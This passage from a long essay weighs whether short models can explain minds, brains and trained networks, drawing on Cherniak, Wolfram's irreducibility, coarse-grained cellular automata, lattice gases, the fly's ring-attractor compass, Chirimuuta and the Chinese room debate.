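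The largest software project under discussion at the time was the control system for the American "Star Wars" missile defence, with up to ten million lines of code. Cherniak estimated that the mind's program was at least 100 times bigger. Studies had found about one bug per 100 statements even in properly tested software. If each of ten million items took 100 statements, the mind's program would have a billion statements and, at the same bug rate, ten million bugs.

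Cherniak concludes that even if Martians gave us the right program for the mind, we could not establish that it was right. Beliefs depend on one another, so an error in one place spreads. Human reasoning also relies on quick, unreliable shortcuts. A correct model has to reproduce these, so a tester would have to distinguish the program's mistakes from the mind's own.

He criticises his field for modelling very small cases and assuming that the full-sized mind will work the same way. A simple way to check n independent beliefs for consistency is to go through all 2^n combinations of true and false. This works in a model with five beliefs, but with 140, a computer that checked one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not have finished even if it had started at the Big Bang.

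Cherniak expected very long proofs to lose their power to convince, because checking them becomes as doubtful as the proofs themselves. That part of his case is now dated. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and passed several independent checks, while Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, wonders whether anyone will ever understand it. So people can now be sure that a proof is correct even if nobody can read it. But the computer had an exact statement to check the proof against, and there is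 no exact statement of what a mind's program should do. Cherniak saw this difficulty too, since which cases a tester should care about depends on human goals and purposes.

Cherniak agrees with Lillicrap and Kording about where the length of the description comes from. He estimates that the genetic plan of the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far fewer than the mind's program would. A compact genetic code could connect the eye to the visual cortex point by point, but it is hard to imagine one for a set of concepts that includes "telephone" and "bachelor". Even so, he thinks people should be able to understand the program's overall plan and any small part that separates cleanly from the rest. He calls giving up on explaining the mind at this level an overreaction.

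### What the success of large networks proves

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) makes a similar argument from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers began by building human knowledge of the problem into their programs. In each field, general methods that used far more computation for search and learning eventually outperformed those programs. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such contents for itself.

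His evidence is about performance. Chess programs based on human theories of the game were weaker than programs based on massive search, but the researchers who built the weaker ones complained that people did not play by searching that way. They may have been right, in which case their programs were still the better models of a human player.

Sutton's later "big world hypothesis" complicates this argument. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes it as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If so, a mind is itself a reduced model of its surroundings, and it functions while leaving most of them out. A small model can therefore be useful even if the world is incompressible, though this leaves open whether anyone can reduce a mind further.

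Dan Hendrycks and a co-author apply the argument to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by identifying what its internal parts compute. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, more than a billion times the size of an explanation a person can keep in mind, which is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a paragraph existed, they argue, engineers could probably have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

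A file's size is only an upper limit on its description length, and the essay itself mentions that networks often behave much the same after engineers remove entire layers. Its better point is that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. Much of a model's complexity is there to handle exceptions, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and his co-author recommend studying trained networks by starting from higher-level patterns of activity, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. They reject a short account of the full mechanism but still expect coarse-grained models to succeed, which is nearly the opposite of Lillicrap and Kording's advice.

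### Processes with no shortcut

Simple models can also fail because a system's behaviour takes too long to work out, even when its description is short. An astronomer can calculate an idealised planet's position a million years from now by putting the date into a formula. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems allow no such shortcut, and that predicting them takes almost as many steps as the systems themselves go through. He calls this property computational irreducibility. Prediction fails in chaotic systems because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, but an irreducible system would be just as hard to predict if we did know them.

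Wolfram illustrates this with cellular automata. The simplest are rows of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

Under Rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour turns black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. A cell with a black left neighbour turns black only if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. If the pattern starts with a single black cell, the column below that cell runs black, white, black, black, black. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about open problems, the column so far looks exactly like the tosses of a fair coin, and nobody can prove whether it ever repeats.

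The column is very compressible, because a few lines of code will print it to any length. But no one knows a quick way to find its billionth cell. This is a problem for Lillicrap and Kording's proposal, because a scientist might know the brain's learning rule completely and still have to run it on a lifetime of data to find out what it produces.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram extends the idea to trained networks. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones happened to fit. He expects no general, human-level account of how a trained network works, but he adds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where a simple law holds.

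### Finding a simple rule inside a complicated one

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such pockets. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N and translated each block into a single coarse cell. A translation succeeds if running the original rule for N steps and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running some coarser rule for one step.

Their example of Rule 146 is small enough to check by hand. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule turns a cell black when the cell and its neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and it produces seemingly random patterns. The example groups cells into blocks of three and counts a block as black only if all three cells are black.

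If three cells in a row are black, the five cells they came from contain three overlapping triples, each of which must be 001, 100 or 111. If the first triple is 001, the second must begin with 01, and no permitted triple does. If the first is 100, the second must be 001, so the third would have to begin with 01, which is again impossible. The first triple must therefore be 111, so the second begins with 11 and must also be 111, and so must the third. Three black cells in a row can therefore only come from five, five from seven, and seven from nine. Conversely, nine black cells in a row always produce at least seven, then five, then three.

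Over three steps, then, a block ends up black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. This is Rule 128, applied to blocks instead of cells. Under this rule, a black stretch loses one block from each end at every coarse step. A stretch of nine black blocks therefore disappears after five coarse steps, which we can work out without computing the 15 steps of Rule 146.

The prediction is exact, but it leaves out most of the pattern. Seven of the eight possible blocks count as white, so once the last black block disappears, the coarse row stays white forever, while the underlying Rule 146 pattern can keep changing.

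Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report that they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the three variants of each made by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for every way of reducing one of the 256 rules to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions, but 20 rules had no reduction within that limit. These were the same 16 plus four that presumably need larger blocks. Their paper leaves open whether the 16 can be coarse-grained at all.

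The rules are less manageable than the figure of 240 suggests. Of Song and Grochow's 56 new reductions, 32 lead to Rules 0 and 255, which turn the whole row white or black in one step. Rule 110 is among the 32. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. They reduced it to Rule 0 by noticing that the block 01010 never appears after the first row. If that block counts as black and all others as white, the coarse row is white from then on. The reduction correctly predicts one feature of an irreducible system, but it is too limited to count as a theory of that system.

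They succeeded with other automata. One with 14 colours can imitate every other cellular automaton, yet a version of it reduces to four colours that never change. These colours show where three kinds of lasting structure are. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping its cells in pairs gives a coarse-grained model that keeps what most people would want to know about the traffic, with three states that correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

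Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, because people seldom need every detail. This is a stronger reply to Wolfram's argument than to Lillicrap and Kording's. Every cell in one of these automata follows the same eight-bit rule. A complete table of what happens to blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but that rule generates all of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that this is why coarse descriptions are so common. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has one at a large enough scale, and they have numerical evidence for this but no proof. The reasoning doesn't apply to a brain in which each cell may be different.

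### Doing everything and explaining something

Lillicrap and Kording make a good case that no short model does everything a mind does. The much stronger claim that no short model explains anything about a mind does not follow. The record of a million coin tosses is as incompressible as a string can be, yet anyone who predicts that it contains between 499,000 and 501,000 heads will be right about 95 per cent of the time. The theory behind this prediction fits in a line and explains why the proportion of heads is so close to a half, even though it cannot reproduce the record.

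Cherniak's estimate of two million memories is a theory of the same kind. It derives the number of memories a person has from three assumptions, without describing any of the memories. The assumptions may be wrong, but an experimenter could test them whatever the memories contained.

A short theory is only useful, however, if it covers something people want to know. Wolfram warns that a large network might show a regular collective rhythm, like the waves in a recording of brain activity, from which we could learn nothing about how it processes information. And some questions are about the exceptions. A simple model of a self-driving car might accurately predict how often it brakes in a year, but be no help to an engineer who needs to know whether it will brake for a child in an unusual costume.

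## The case for simple models

People who defend simple models of the mind make two different claims. The strong claim is that a simple model can capture what produces a behaviour, because most of the detail it leaves out makes no difference. Its defenders have to show that the missing detail is irrelevant. The modest claim is that nobody can learn about something as complicated as a brain without simplifying it, whether or not the brain is simple underneath. Its defenders don't have to show that the missing detail is irrelevant, but they can't treat a successful model as a description of the brain.

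### Knowing what a system will do without running it

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) take their standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Physicists, for example, know a good deal about how fluids flow without solving the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, in every case. Gao and Ganguli would not say that neuroscientists understood a brain circuit if they could predict what the animal would do only by running a computer model of the circuit, even if the model were correct down to the ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane).

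The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron meets this standard, because we can tell without a simulation that the cell does not fire unless the input R·I exceeds the gap between its resting voltage and its threshold. Rule 30 is a tiny rule, but as far as anyone knows, it does not meet the standard for the column below its first black cell. So a short description is not enough for understanding in Feynman's sense.

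De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, use a very similar test. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". De Regt and colleagues think passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and that the test suits physics better than most other fields. They also stress that the result depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge. This matters for the threshold argument, which assumes that people can grasp only models below some level of complexity, because training and better diagrams can raise that level.

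Gao and Ganguli want a hierarchy of models of the same circuit, from detailed to very coarse, each of which predicts behaviour at its own resolution. By moving up and down the hierarchy, researchers would learn which details matter for a given behaviour. This also avoids Bonini's paradox, because the detailed model doesn't have to be understandable if there are simpler ones above it.

At the pace of progress in 2015, experimenters were more than a century away from recording every neuron in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. But there was some evidence that simple models could describe brains. In many experiments, on animals from insects to monkeys, the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons follows a much smaller number of shared patterns. The dimension of the data is the number of patterns needed to account for some fixed share of the variation.

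Gao and Ganguli proved that this dimension can't exceed a quantity they call neuronal task complexity, however many neurons the experimenters record. Task complexity is roughly the number of different activity patterns that could appear in an experiment, given the limited range of things the animal does and how smoothly its brain activity changes between them. If the patterns are spread randomly enough across the neurons, the number of neurons that experimenters need to record grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. All else being equal, a rise in complexity from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of neurons needed.

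The theorem helps justify studying a large circuit through a small sample, but it weakens the case that brains are simple. In recordings from monkeys that reached in one of eight directions, Gao and Ganguli confirmed that the low dimension of the neural activity came from the task. Activity in the motor cortex is simple when the task is simple, and adding electrodes won't change that, so Gao and Ganguli recommend harder tasks.

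### Crude particles that flow like water

Fluids are the standard example of a system whose details don't matter, and physicists can show why. Rothman and Zaleski (2009), in *A simple model of fluid mechanics*, point out that nearly all fluids, from the simplest gas to a complicated mixture such as milk, obey the same equations of flow. They ask how simple a model can be and still obey those equations.

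A lattice gas is extremely simple. Its particles move along a hexagonal grid in only six directions, all at the same speed, and each reaches the next point on the grid at every time step. When particles meet, a collision rule may change their directions but preserves their number and total momentum. For example, two particles that collide head-on can leave in opposite directions along another line of the grid, since their total momentum is zero before and after. The modeller then averages over large patches of the grid to get the density and speed of the flow.

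Up close, the particles look nothing like water. But if they flow slowly through a pipe, their average speed follows the same parabola as a real fluid's. It is highest at the centre, falls to three-quarters of that halfway from the centre to the wall, and reaches zero at the wall.

Most of the detail disappears in the averaging, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a coin toss counts as +1 or −1. Adding two tosses and dividing by √2 keeps the spread of the results the same. Two of those results can then be combined in the same way, and so on. Statisticians measure one aspect of a distribution's shape by its excess kurtosis, which is 0 for the bell curve, −2 for the coin and about −1.27 for an ordinary die. Each round of combining halves this number. After ten rounds, the coin and the die are both within 0.002 of zero, and anyone who saw only the results would have great difficulty telling which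 was which. A round leaves the bell curve unchanged, so the curve is a fixed point of the procedure. But some quantities with very heavy tails never settle into a bell curve.

Physicists do something similar to whole systems with a set of methods called the renormalisation group, in which they replace each block of a system with an average, rescale and repeat. Systems that end up at the same fixed point belong to the same universality class and behave alike on a large scale. The features that matter for fluids are local interactions between particles, collisions that conserve certain quantities, and a flow with the right symmetry. Wolfram notes in an early paper on lattice gases that the way molecules interact can alter a fluid's viscosity but not the basic form of its equations. The shape of the model's grid does matter. According to Wolfram Science's *Cellular automaton fluids*, the simplest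 rules have trouble reproducing a flow that behaves the same in every direction, so modellers use a hexagonal grid instead of a square one.

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) build a theory of explanation on this example. A minimal model keeps only the features that all systems with a given pattern share. Batterman and Rice argue that such a model explains the pattern because there is an account of why the differences between the systems are irrelevant. Most philosophers would say instead that it explains the pattern because it gets the shared features right.

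Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. If a lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, but no scientist thinks it does. Membership in the class also looks like one more feature the model and the fluid share, and Batterman and Rice reject accounts that rely on shared features. Finally, an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry is not incomplete just because it leaves the symmetry unexplained.

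*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that they wanted to explain why so many different systems behave alike, not to explain one particular fluid. To do that, they had to show that the differences between the systems don't matter. Until somebody has shown this, the match between a lattice gas and water might be a coincidence. That answers Lange's complaint about direction, but it sets a high standard for psychology and neuroscience, where a simple model often fits the data but nobody has derived why the details it omits don't matter. Even for fluids, the simplification is justified for only some behaviour. Shalizi recalls that people once hoped to solve the problem of turbulence with lattice gases, but did not succeed.

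### When more detail helps

Mechanist philosophers such as Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it and how those parts work together. Critics have taken them to mean that a more detailed model is always better. Craver denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving things out.

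For a mechanist, extra detail improves an explanation if it is relevant to the thing being explained, so the detail needed depends on the question. To explain why a cell fires at all, it is enough to know that the input exceeds the gap between rest and threshold. To explain why it fires 38 times a second and not 45, one also needs the time constant and the pause after each spike. The shape of the spike is irrelevant to both questions, but it is what someone studying how a cell produces a spike needs to explain.

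The mechanists are closer to Batterman and Rice on this point than the dispute suggests. Both sides let a modeller drop irrelevant detail, and both need a way to tell which detail is irrelevant. The averaging argument provides one for fluids. But as Lillicrap and Kording objected, the parts of a brain are not interchangeable, so there is no reason to expect the same argument to work there.

Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) offer a different reason why simple models might work in the brain in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*. They observe that some of the most useful models in neuroscience were not made by simplifying a detailed one. The "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to a single concept, began around 1969 as part of a joke about a surgeon who removed concepts from a patient's memory. Experimenters later found a cell that responded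 to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Neuroscientists no longer believe that each concept is represented by a single cell, but they do think that relatively few cells respond to each one.

Gorban and his co-authors give a geometric explanation. A signal of n numbers reaching a cell can be treated as an arrow of length one in n-dimensional space. Suppose the cell fires when the cosine of the angle between this arrow and the cell's own preferred arrow is at least 0.5. In three dimensions, a quarter of all randomly chosen arrows would set the cell off, but in 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 250,000 would. A very simple cell can therefore be extremely selective if its input has enough dimensions. Real signals are not random arrows, however, and two photographs of similar faces may be hard to tell apart in any number of dimensions. The example is still interesting for the threshold argument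 because a scaled-down model with three inputs would miss the selectivity, yet the explanation takes only a few lines.

### A compass made from a ring of cells

The sense of direction is probably the strong claim's best success. Rats and other mammals have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal's head points a particular way. The cells keep firing in darkness, and the active cells change as the animal turns. So the brain must store a heading and update it from the animal's own movements.

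Theorists worked out how a neural circuit could track head direction before anyone could observe one in detail. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) lists early models by William Skaggs, David Redish, Kechen Zhang and others, and says that only recent studies of fruit flies revealed the detailed circuit. These models arrange cells in an imaginary circle, with each cell standing for one direction. Nearby cells excite one another, and all the cells inhibit one another. The result is a ring attractor, a network that settles into a single "bump" of activity somewhere on the circle.

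A toy version with eight on-off cells is small enough to check by hand. Cells 1 to 8 sit 45 degrees apart around the circle. Each active cell adds 2 to its own input and to that of each neighbour, and subtracts 1 from the input of every cell, including itself. At the next step, a cell is on if its total input is above zero.

If cells 1, 2 and 3 start on, every cell loses 3. Cell 2 gets 6 − 3 = 3, and cells 1 and 3 get 4 − 3 = 1, so all three stay on. Cells 4 and 8 get 2 − 3 = −1 and stay off, as do the rest. The bump lasts indefinitely without input, which is how the ring keeps a heading in the dark.

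Suppose noise also switches on cell 6, far from the bump. Every cell then loses 4, so only cell 2 stays on, with 6 − 4 = 2. At the next step, cell 2 switches cells 1 and 3 back on, which restores the bump without the stray activity.

For the bump to follow a turn, the excitation has to shift. While the animal turns one way, each active cell excites itself and the next two cells in that direction, rather than itself and one neighbour on each side. Cells 2, 3 and 4 are then active and cell 1 is off, so the bump moves one place for each step of the turn. When the turn ends, the connections return to normal and the bump stays where it is. More realistic models use graded activity, and an ideal ring attractor can hold the bump at any point on the circle.

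In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump like this in the fruit fly, in a set of "compass neurons" in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure near the middle of the brain. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes how the bump follows the fly's turns, stays in place when the fly stops and keeps tracking movement in darkness. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) adds that when the fly sees two competing stimuli, the bump locks onto one and only occasionally switches to the other. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a separate population of neurons that carries the speed of the turn and shifts the bump.

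Levenstein and colleagues remark that theorists in neuroscience have often predicted a mechanism decades before experimenters confirmed it. The ring attractor is a good example. Its theorists left out almost all the biological detail of neurons but still got the arrangement of the connections roughly right, in an animal they weren't modelling.

The ring attractor model does not fit the fly's compass perfectly. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study based on a map of the region's neurons and connections, reports that the compass activity resembles a ring attractor's but comes from the interaction of several types of neuron. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* uses a version with four types, three excitatory and one inhibitory. The bump of activity also sometimes jumps instead of sliding. *In silico Interrogation of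 Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* treats these jumps as a departure from the continuous movement of a ring attractor, but Kakaria and de Bivort consider both sliding and jumping normal for one, in which case observing either does little to test the model.

Some of the close agreements between model and fly are also less impressive than they look. In *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, the simulated bump is 82.7 degrees wide and the measured one 82.3, but the modellers chose the strength of the excitation to match the measured width.

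The evidence from the fly also doesn't settle whether the model is right for mammals, the animals theorists had proposed it for. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that the compass neurons form a ring in the fruit fly and an arc in locusts and bees, whereas the head-direction cells of mammals are scattered over several brain regions. The theory requires only that the connections form a ring, not the cells themselves, but nobody has yet been able to measure how the mammalian cells connect to one another.

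### Details that serve and details that constrain

A heading is a single number, and the fly's compass only has to add up turns. Lillicrap and Kording had already exempted domains this simple from their argument. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, also count ring attractors among the successes involving simple, well-defined algorithms, and accept that nobody has a comparably precise account of vision or language. They still think the lesson is general. They define an algorithm as a set of steps that solves a problem by manipulating data in a particular format, and argue that the algorithms a brain learns depend heavily on its biology, but only on a few details of it.

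Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that serve an algorithm from details that constrain which algorithm a system can use. In a computer, the treatment of the silicon serves, because the chip wouldn't work without it, but it doesn't favour one program over another. The size of the memory constrains, because some programs won't fit. In a brain, neurons have more kinds of ion channel than they strictly need. This serves, because it keeps the neurons working when the temperature changes, whatever they are computing. A connection between neurons can learn only from signals that reach it, which is a constraint because it makes it implausible that brains use the exact form of backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, a modeller can drop the details that serve but has to keep the ones that constrain.

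The two constraints they emphasise most are that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. They illustrate the effect with two neurons that represent two independent quantities, say the brightness of a light and the loudness of a sound, each measured from its average and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each quantity could have its own neuron, or the two could be mixed, so that one neuron carries (brightness + loudness)/√2 and the other carries (brightness − loudness)/√2. Both codes contain the same information.

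A neuron's energy use can be measured by its average squared firing rate. If rates could be negative, each neuron would use 1/3 under either code. But they can't, so each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from falling below zero. An unmixed signal never falls below −1, so it needs a baseline of 1, and the neuron uses 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33. A mixed signal can fall to −2/√2, or about −1.41, so it needs a baseline of 1.41, whose square is 2, and the neuron uses about 2.33. The mixed code therefore uses 75 per cent more energy, and a brain that saves energy should end up with one neuron for brightness and one for loudness.

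The advantage of separate neurons depends on the world as well as the neurons. The mixed code needs its high baseline because brightness and loudness can both be extreme at the same time. If they never were, the advantage would shrink or disappear. Whittington and Dorrell use this to explain why some cells that map an animal's surroundings keep a regular pattern in some conditions and distort it near a reward.

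In the two-neuron example, the constraints affect only how the brain stores the information, but they can also change the algorithm. In another example, an artificial network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also indicates the answer, and the gap between its values for "yes" and "no" may be large or small. When the gap is large, the trained network uses two neurons to read the answer from the third input. When the gap is small, it computes the answer from the first two inputs, with a separate neuron for each of the four cases. Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, attributed the switch to how fast the network learns each solution. Whittington and Dorrell show that penalizing energy use also produces the switch, presumably because a network needs strong connections to amplify a small gap, and these use more energy.

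In this case, looking at the individual neurons reveals which method the network is using. Whittington and Dorrell therefore defend models that keep single neurons, however simplified, against models that keep only summaries of a population. Place cells fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and grid cells fire at many regularly spaced spots. The two types appear to do different jobs, but a standard low-dimensional summary of their activity looks much the same for both while a rodent explores a box. A coarse-grained model built on that summary could confuse them. Whittington and Dorrell concede that the comparison is slightly unfair, since other analyses of the same populations would reveal the difference.

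They guess that ion channels, spikes, dendrites (a neuron's input branches), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and brain rhythms play a lesser role in shaping algorithms in most known cases, with exceptions such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes. They call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". To test it properly, researchers would have to know what a brain area computes and be able to work out its algorithm, but in vision they often don't even know the task.

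A further difficulty is that the few biological details have their effect only in combination with the task and the network's architecture, and the task may not have a short description. Recognising a balloon depends on facts about balloons, whatever a neuron's energy budget. So even if Whittington and Dorrell are right that very little biology matters, Lillicrap and Kording could still be right that no compact model does what a person does.

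### Simplifying without believing the result

Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, agrees that neuroscience needs simple models but denies that a model's success shows the brain is simple. The brain has about 85 billion neurons, though she doesn't think numbers are the main problem. Like Lillicrap and Kording, she stresses that neurons, unlike atoms, differ from one another and change with experience. Each neuron in the cortex connects to around 10,000 others, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the others are doing. A neuron's parts are also complicated, with a single synapse containing 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein.

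According to Chirimuuta, scientists cope with this in three main ways. They describe the brain in mathematics, study it under artificially simple conditions, and compare it to something familiar, such as a computer. Even counting involves simplification. She quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson's observation that to count fifty sheep we have to ignore the differences by which the shepherd recognises each one. Laboratory work produces an "ideal pattern", more regular than anything in an ordinary brain. As a student, Chirimuuta treated neurons in the visual cortex as simple filters that detect edges and tried to predict how people would compare ordinary photographs. The results were mixed, and it puzzled her that such drastic simplification had any hope of working.

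She calls her position haptic realism, after the sense of active touch. *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* explains that scientists shape the things they study in order to predict and control them, much as a hand explores an object by handling it. On this view, scientists gain real knowledge of a real brain, but only of the brain as simplified for a purpose. She also warns against treating the patterns in a model as features of the brain itself, a position she calls formal idealism.

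This puts her at odds with Batterman and Rice's approach, or at least with any attempt to extend it beyond physics. She argues that physical systems, unlike living ones, soon break down into parts that are much alike. To her, calling a detail "irrelevant" always raises the questions "to whom?" and "for what purposes?" She also cites Gao and Ganguli in support. Neurons adapt to what an experimenter shows them, so simple stimuli can produce simple responses, and it would be a mistake to assume that the brain will respond as simply outside the laboratory.

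But she isn't making the threshold argument either. Many of her examples are models that successfully predict or control something, and she objects only to what people conclude from them about the brain. Her objection also doesn't depend on size. She points out that the workings of even the roundworm *C. elegans*'s nervous system, which has 302 neurons, are far from obvious.

She comes closer to the threshold argument when she claims that only living things have minds. In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, a summary of the debate about her book, Haueis (2026) reports that Zed Adams and Jake Browning find two possible arguments for this claim. One is that minds require biological complexity, such as chemical processes inside neurons that no digital system can emulate. If that is true, nobody could build a mind from simplified parts, but people might still learn a great deal about minds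 from models that have no mind.

Some of Chirimuuta's critics think she concedes too much. According to Haueis, the philosopher Zoe Drayson argues that a realist can accept a convoluted theory as long as it gives knowledge of the world. Drayson also argues that the practical aims behind a discovery don't bear on whether the result is true. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, finds the book inconsistent in places. For example, Chirimuuta says flatly that the brain could not be a computer, which seems to be the kind of claim about the real brain that her own view rules out. Burnston also thinks she makes scientific frameworks look more rigid than they are, since researchers often revise and combine them.

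The fly's compass is a hard case for the view that such patterns exist only in the models. Theorists had proposed on separate grounds that a bump of activity moving around a ring of neurons could track an animal's heading. Physiologists then saw the bump in living flies, and anatomists who traced the wiring found connections that could produce it. It would be odd for three such different methods to agree on a pattern that wasn't there. The fly also needs the bump to hold a steady heading as it walks or flies. But the early recordings came from flies fixed in place in front of artificial scenery, and the circuit has more types of cell than the theory called for. Physicists can calculate which differences between fluids disappear on a large scale, but nobody has done the same for the compass. So although there is good evidence that flies have something like a ring attractor, it remains unclear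 how much of the rest of the circuit they could do without.

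## Thought experiments, toy worlds and idealised agents as small models of intelligence

Biologists could check the ring attractor model against a living fly. Philosophers and computer scientists who ask what intelligence in general requires have seldom had anything so definite to check their small models against. Some of these models are imaginary machines, others are programs confined to a very simple world, and a few are mathematical agents with unlimited computing power. Critics have said that each kind leaves out what matters most.

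### The Chinese room

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) restates an argument he first published in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he cannot read. An English rule book tells him which characters to hand out in response to the ones people hand in, identifying them only by shape. The rules are so good that his replies pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concludes that running the right program is never enough for understanding. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that anything that runs the right program thereby has a mind. He doesn't object to using computer models to study minds, as scientists use them to study the weather.

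Searle's Chinese room is a simplified model of a machine that can talk about anything. It leaves out how long the rule book is and how long each answer takes. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett cites the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the program needs as many, and Searle performs one a second without a break, he will take about 32 million years to match one second of a Chinese speaker's thinking.

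The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argue that nobody should trust an intuition about a room like Searle's. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected little from programs that manipulate symbols by rules. But they answer him with a "luminous room" in *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have had a man pump a bar magnet up and down in a dark room, then pointed out that the room stayed dark. This wouldn't have refuted Maxwell, who was right. The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10^15, and they are far too weak to see. At one stroke a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long, while a wave of green light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre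 long.

Searle had also described a "Chinese gym", where a hall full of English speakers play the units of a neural network. The Churchlands reply that a brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, so a fair simulation with a person for every neuron and a child for every connection needs at least 10^14 people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands think that if somebody assembled such a crowd and copied the pathways of a real brain, we should assume by default that it would think.

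The Churchlands use the threshold argument to defend machines, though people usually use it to doubt that a machine or a model can capture a mind. They argue that Searle's examples are too small for anyone to judge what a full-sized system would do.

The luminous room doesn't quite support a threshold, though. In Maxwell's theory, nothing new happens when the waves become visible. The threshold is in the human eye, and a physicist with an instrument that detects slow waves could learn much about light from the man with the magnet. The example shows that people can misjudge a small model by looking at it, which is a weaker claim than saying the model lacks the phenomenon.

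Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that can't work out quickly enough what is happening around it cannot look after itself. But he denies that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect of its own. If two machines run the same program and one is a million times slower, only the fast one can steer a body through the world. If the world slowed down by the same factor, the slow machine would do just as well. So the threshold depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine.

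One of Dennett's examples shows how a simpler system can do the same work as a more complex one by taking longer. On a flat surface, wires that connect each of five points to all the others must cross somewhere, and a critic of the novel *Flatland* argued that two-dimensional creatures therefore couldn't be intelligent. Dennett answers that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights, so a flat brain could compute whatever a solid one can, but more slowly.

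Dennett thought it quite possible that no digital computer would ever be fast enough. He was ready to bet that anything as quick-witted as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain controlling it. Computers now drive cars through traffic and hold spoken conversations in real time, so the bet looks much worse than it did in 1987. Other philosophers never accepted that speed was the issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Tim Maudlin argues that extreme slowness is compatible with thought. Meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

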